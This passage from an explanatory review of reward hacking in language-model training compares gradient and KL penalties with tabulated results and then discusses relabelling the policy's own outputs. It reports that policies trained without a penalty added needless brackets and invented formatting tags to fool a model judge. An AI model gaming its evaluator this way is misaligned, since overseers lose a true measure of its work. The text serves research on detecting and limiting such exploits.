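Ackermann and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a flatter region lowers an upper limit on how often the policy produces such pairs. The proof requires actions to be continuous and normally distributed, but language models choose discrete tokens, so the evidence for them is experimental.

The researchers tested the method on open-ended instructions and on the GSM8K mathematics problems. For the instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied both the training labels and the final judgements. For the mathematics, either a fixed rule or a 1.5-billion-parameter language model checked the answers during training, and the table gives true accuracy on new problems.

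| Task and size of policy | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5 billion, win rate | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, 1.5 billion, win rate | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3 billion, win rate | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics with rule, 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics with model as judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
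| Mathematics with model as judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Policies trained without a penalty learned to add unnecessary brackets and invented formatting tags, which fooled the model judging their mathematics. As this began, the gradient grew and true accuracy fell. Policies trained with the gradient penalty did not do this and ended with higher accuracy than those trained with a KL penalty.

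The comparison with the KL penalty is more convincing in the instruction experiment, where the researchers tuned the strength of both penalties. In the mathematics experiment, they used conservative settings from the earlier experiments without further tuning. They also repeated the instruction experiment three times at 1.5 billion parameters. The gradient penalty did better in the two runs with less accurate reward models, but resets did better in the run with the most accurate one, by 42.4% to 40.2%.

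Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy score can be wrong even in a flat region. In the earlier word-count example, the proxy score rises steadily with length, so there is no sharp peak to show that 100-word answers are bad. The gradient can also disappear when a policy has fully adopted an exploit. If a single weight controls the log-odds of exploits, the gradient is α(1 − α)Δ, where α is the share of outputs that are exploits and Δ is their advantage. This is close to zero both when exploits are very rare and when nearly every output is one, so a small gradient does not prove that the score is accurate.

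### Labelling the policy's own outputs

A more direct way to correct the score is to collect new labels on the policy's current outputs, retrain the reward model with them, and continue training the policy. Outputs that the base model rarely produced may by then be common enough to appear in the new data.

The timing of new labels matters because exploits can spread abruptly. In the one-in-a-million example with a 2-point advantage, 1,000 new comparisons would cover 2,000 responses. At β = 0.5, these would probably include no exploits. At β = 0.25, they would include about 6, and at β = 0.20, about 44, although exploits would still make up only 2.2% of the policy's outputs. Labels collected at that point could correct the score before a weaker penalty makes most outputs exploits. A KL penalty and new labels therefore work well together, because the penalty can slow the policy's change long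 enough for labellers to see which outputs are becoming common.

The reinforcement learning curve that Gao and colleagues fitted in 2022 gives a rough prediction of the benefit. With d = √KL, the gold score after one round is d(α − β ln d), where α and β are again the fitted constants. Suppose that k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, with a newly trained reward model each time. The total is

k × (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d) + β d ln k.

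The predicted gain over a single round is therefore β d ln k. With the earlier made-up values α = 1 and β = 1/2, splitting the distance to the single-round peak into four rounds would raise the gold score at that distance from 1.36 to 3.24.

This prediction assumes that every new reward model has the same fitted constants, and that the distances add up as if every round moved the policy in the same direction. It also applies the curve close to the start of each round, where the curve probably fails. The formula implies that the gain grows without limit with the number of rounds, which can't be right. The prediction extrapolates from single-round experiments and is of little use for deciding how many rounds are worth running.

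OpenAI's Reddit summariser offers some practical support, since its reward models learned partly from summaries by earlier policies. But OpenAI did not compare it with an otherwise identical policy trained without the labels on those summaries, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

New labels are also expensive, and it is hard to choose which outputs most need them. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which choosing examples by how much an ensemble of reward models disagreed was no better than choosing them at random. Eisenstein and colleagues note that this may be because all the reward models in that experiment came from the same pretrained model.

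More labels can correct only the errors that labellers notice. The labellers who preferred summaries copied from Reddit posts would probably have preferred them in every round. A retrained reward model may also have new errors on outputs that neither the old nor the new policy has produced, and further optimisation could make those outputs common.
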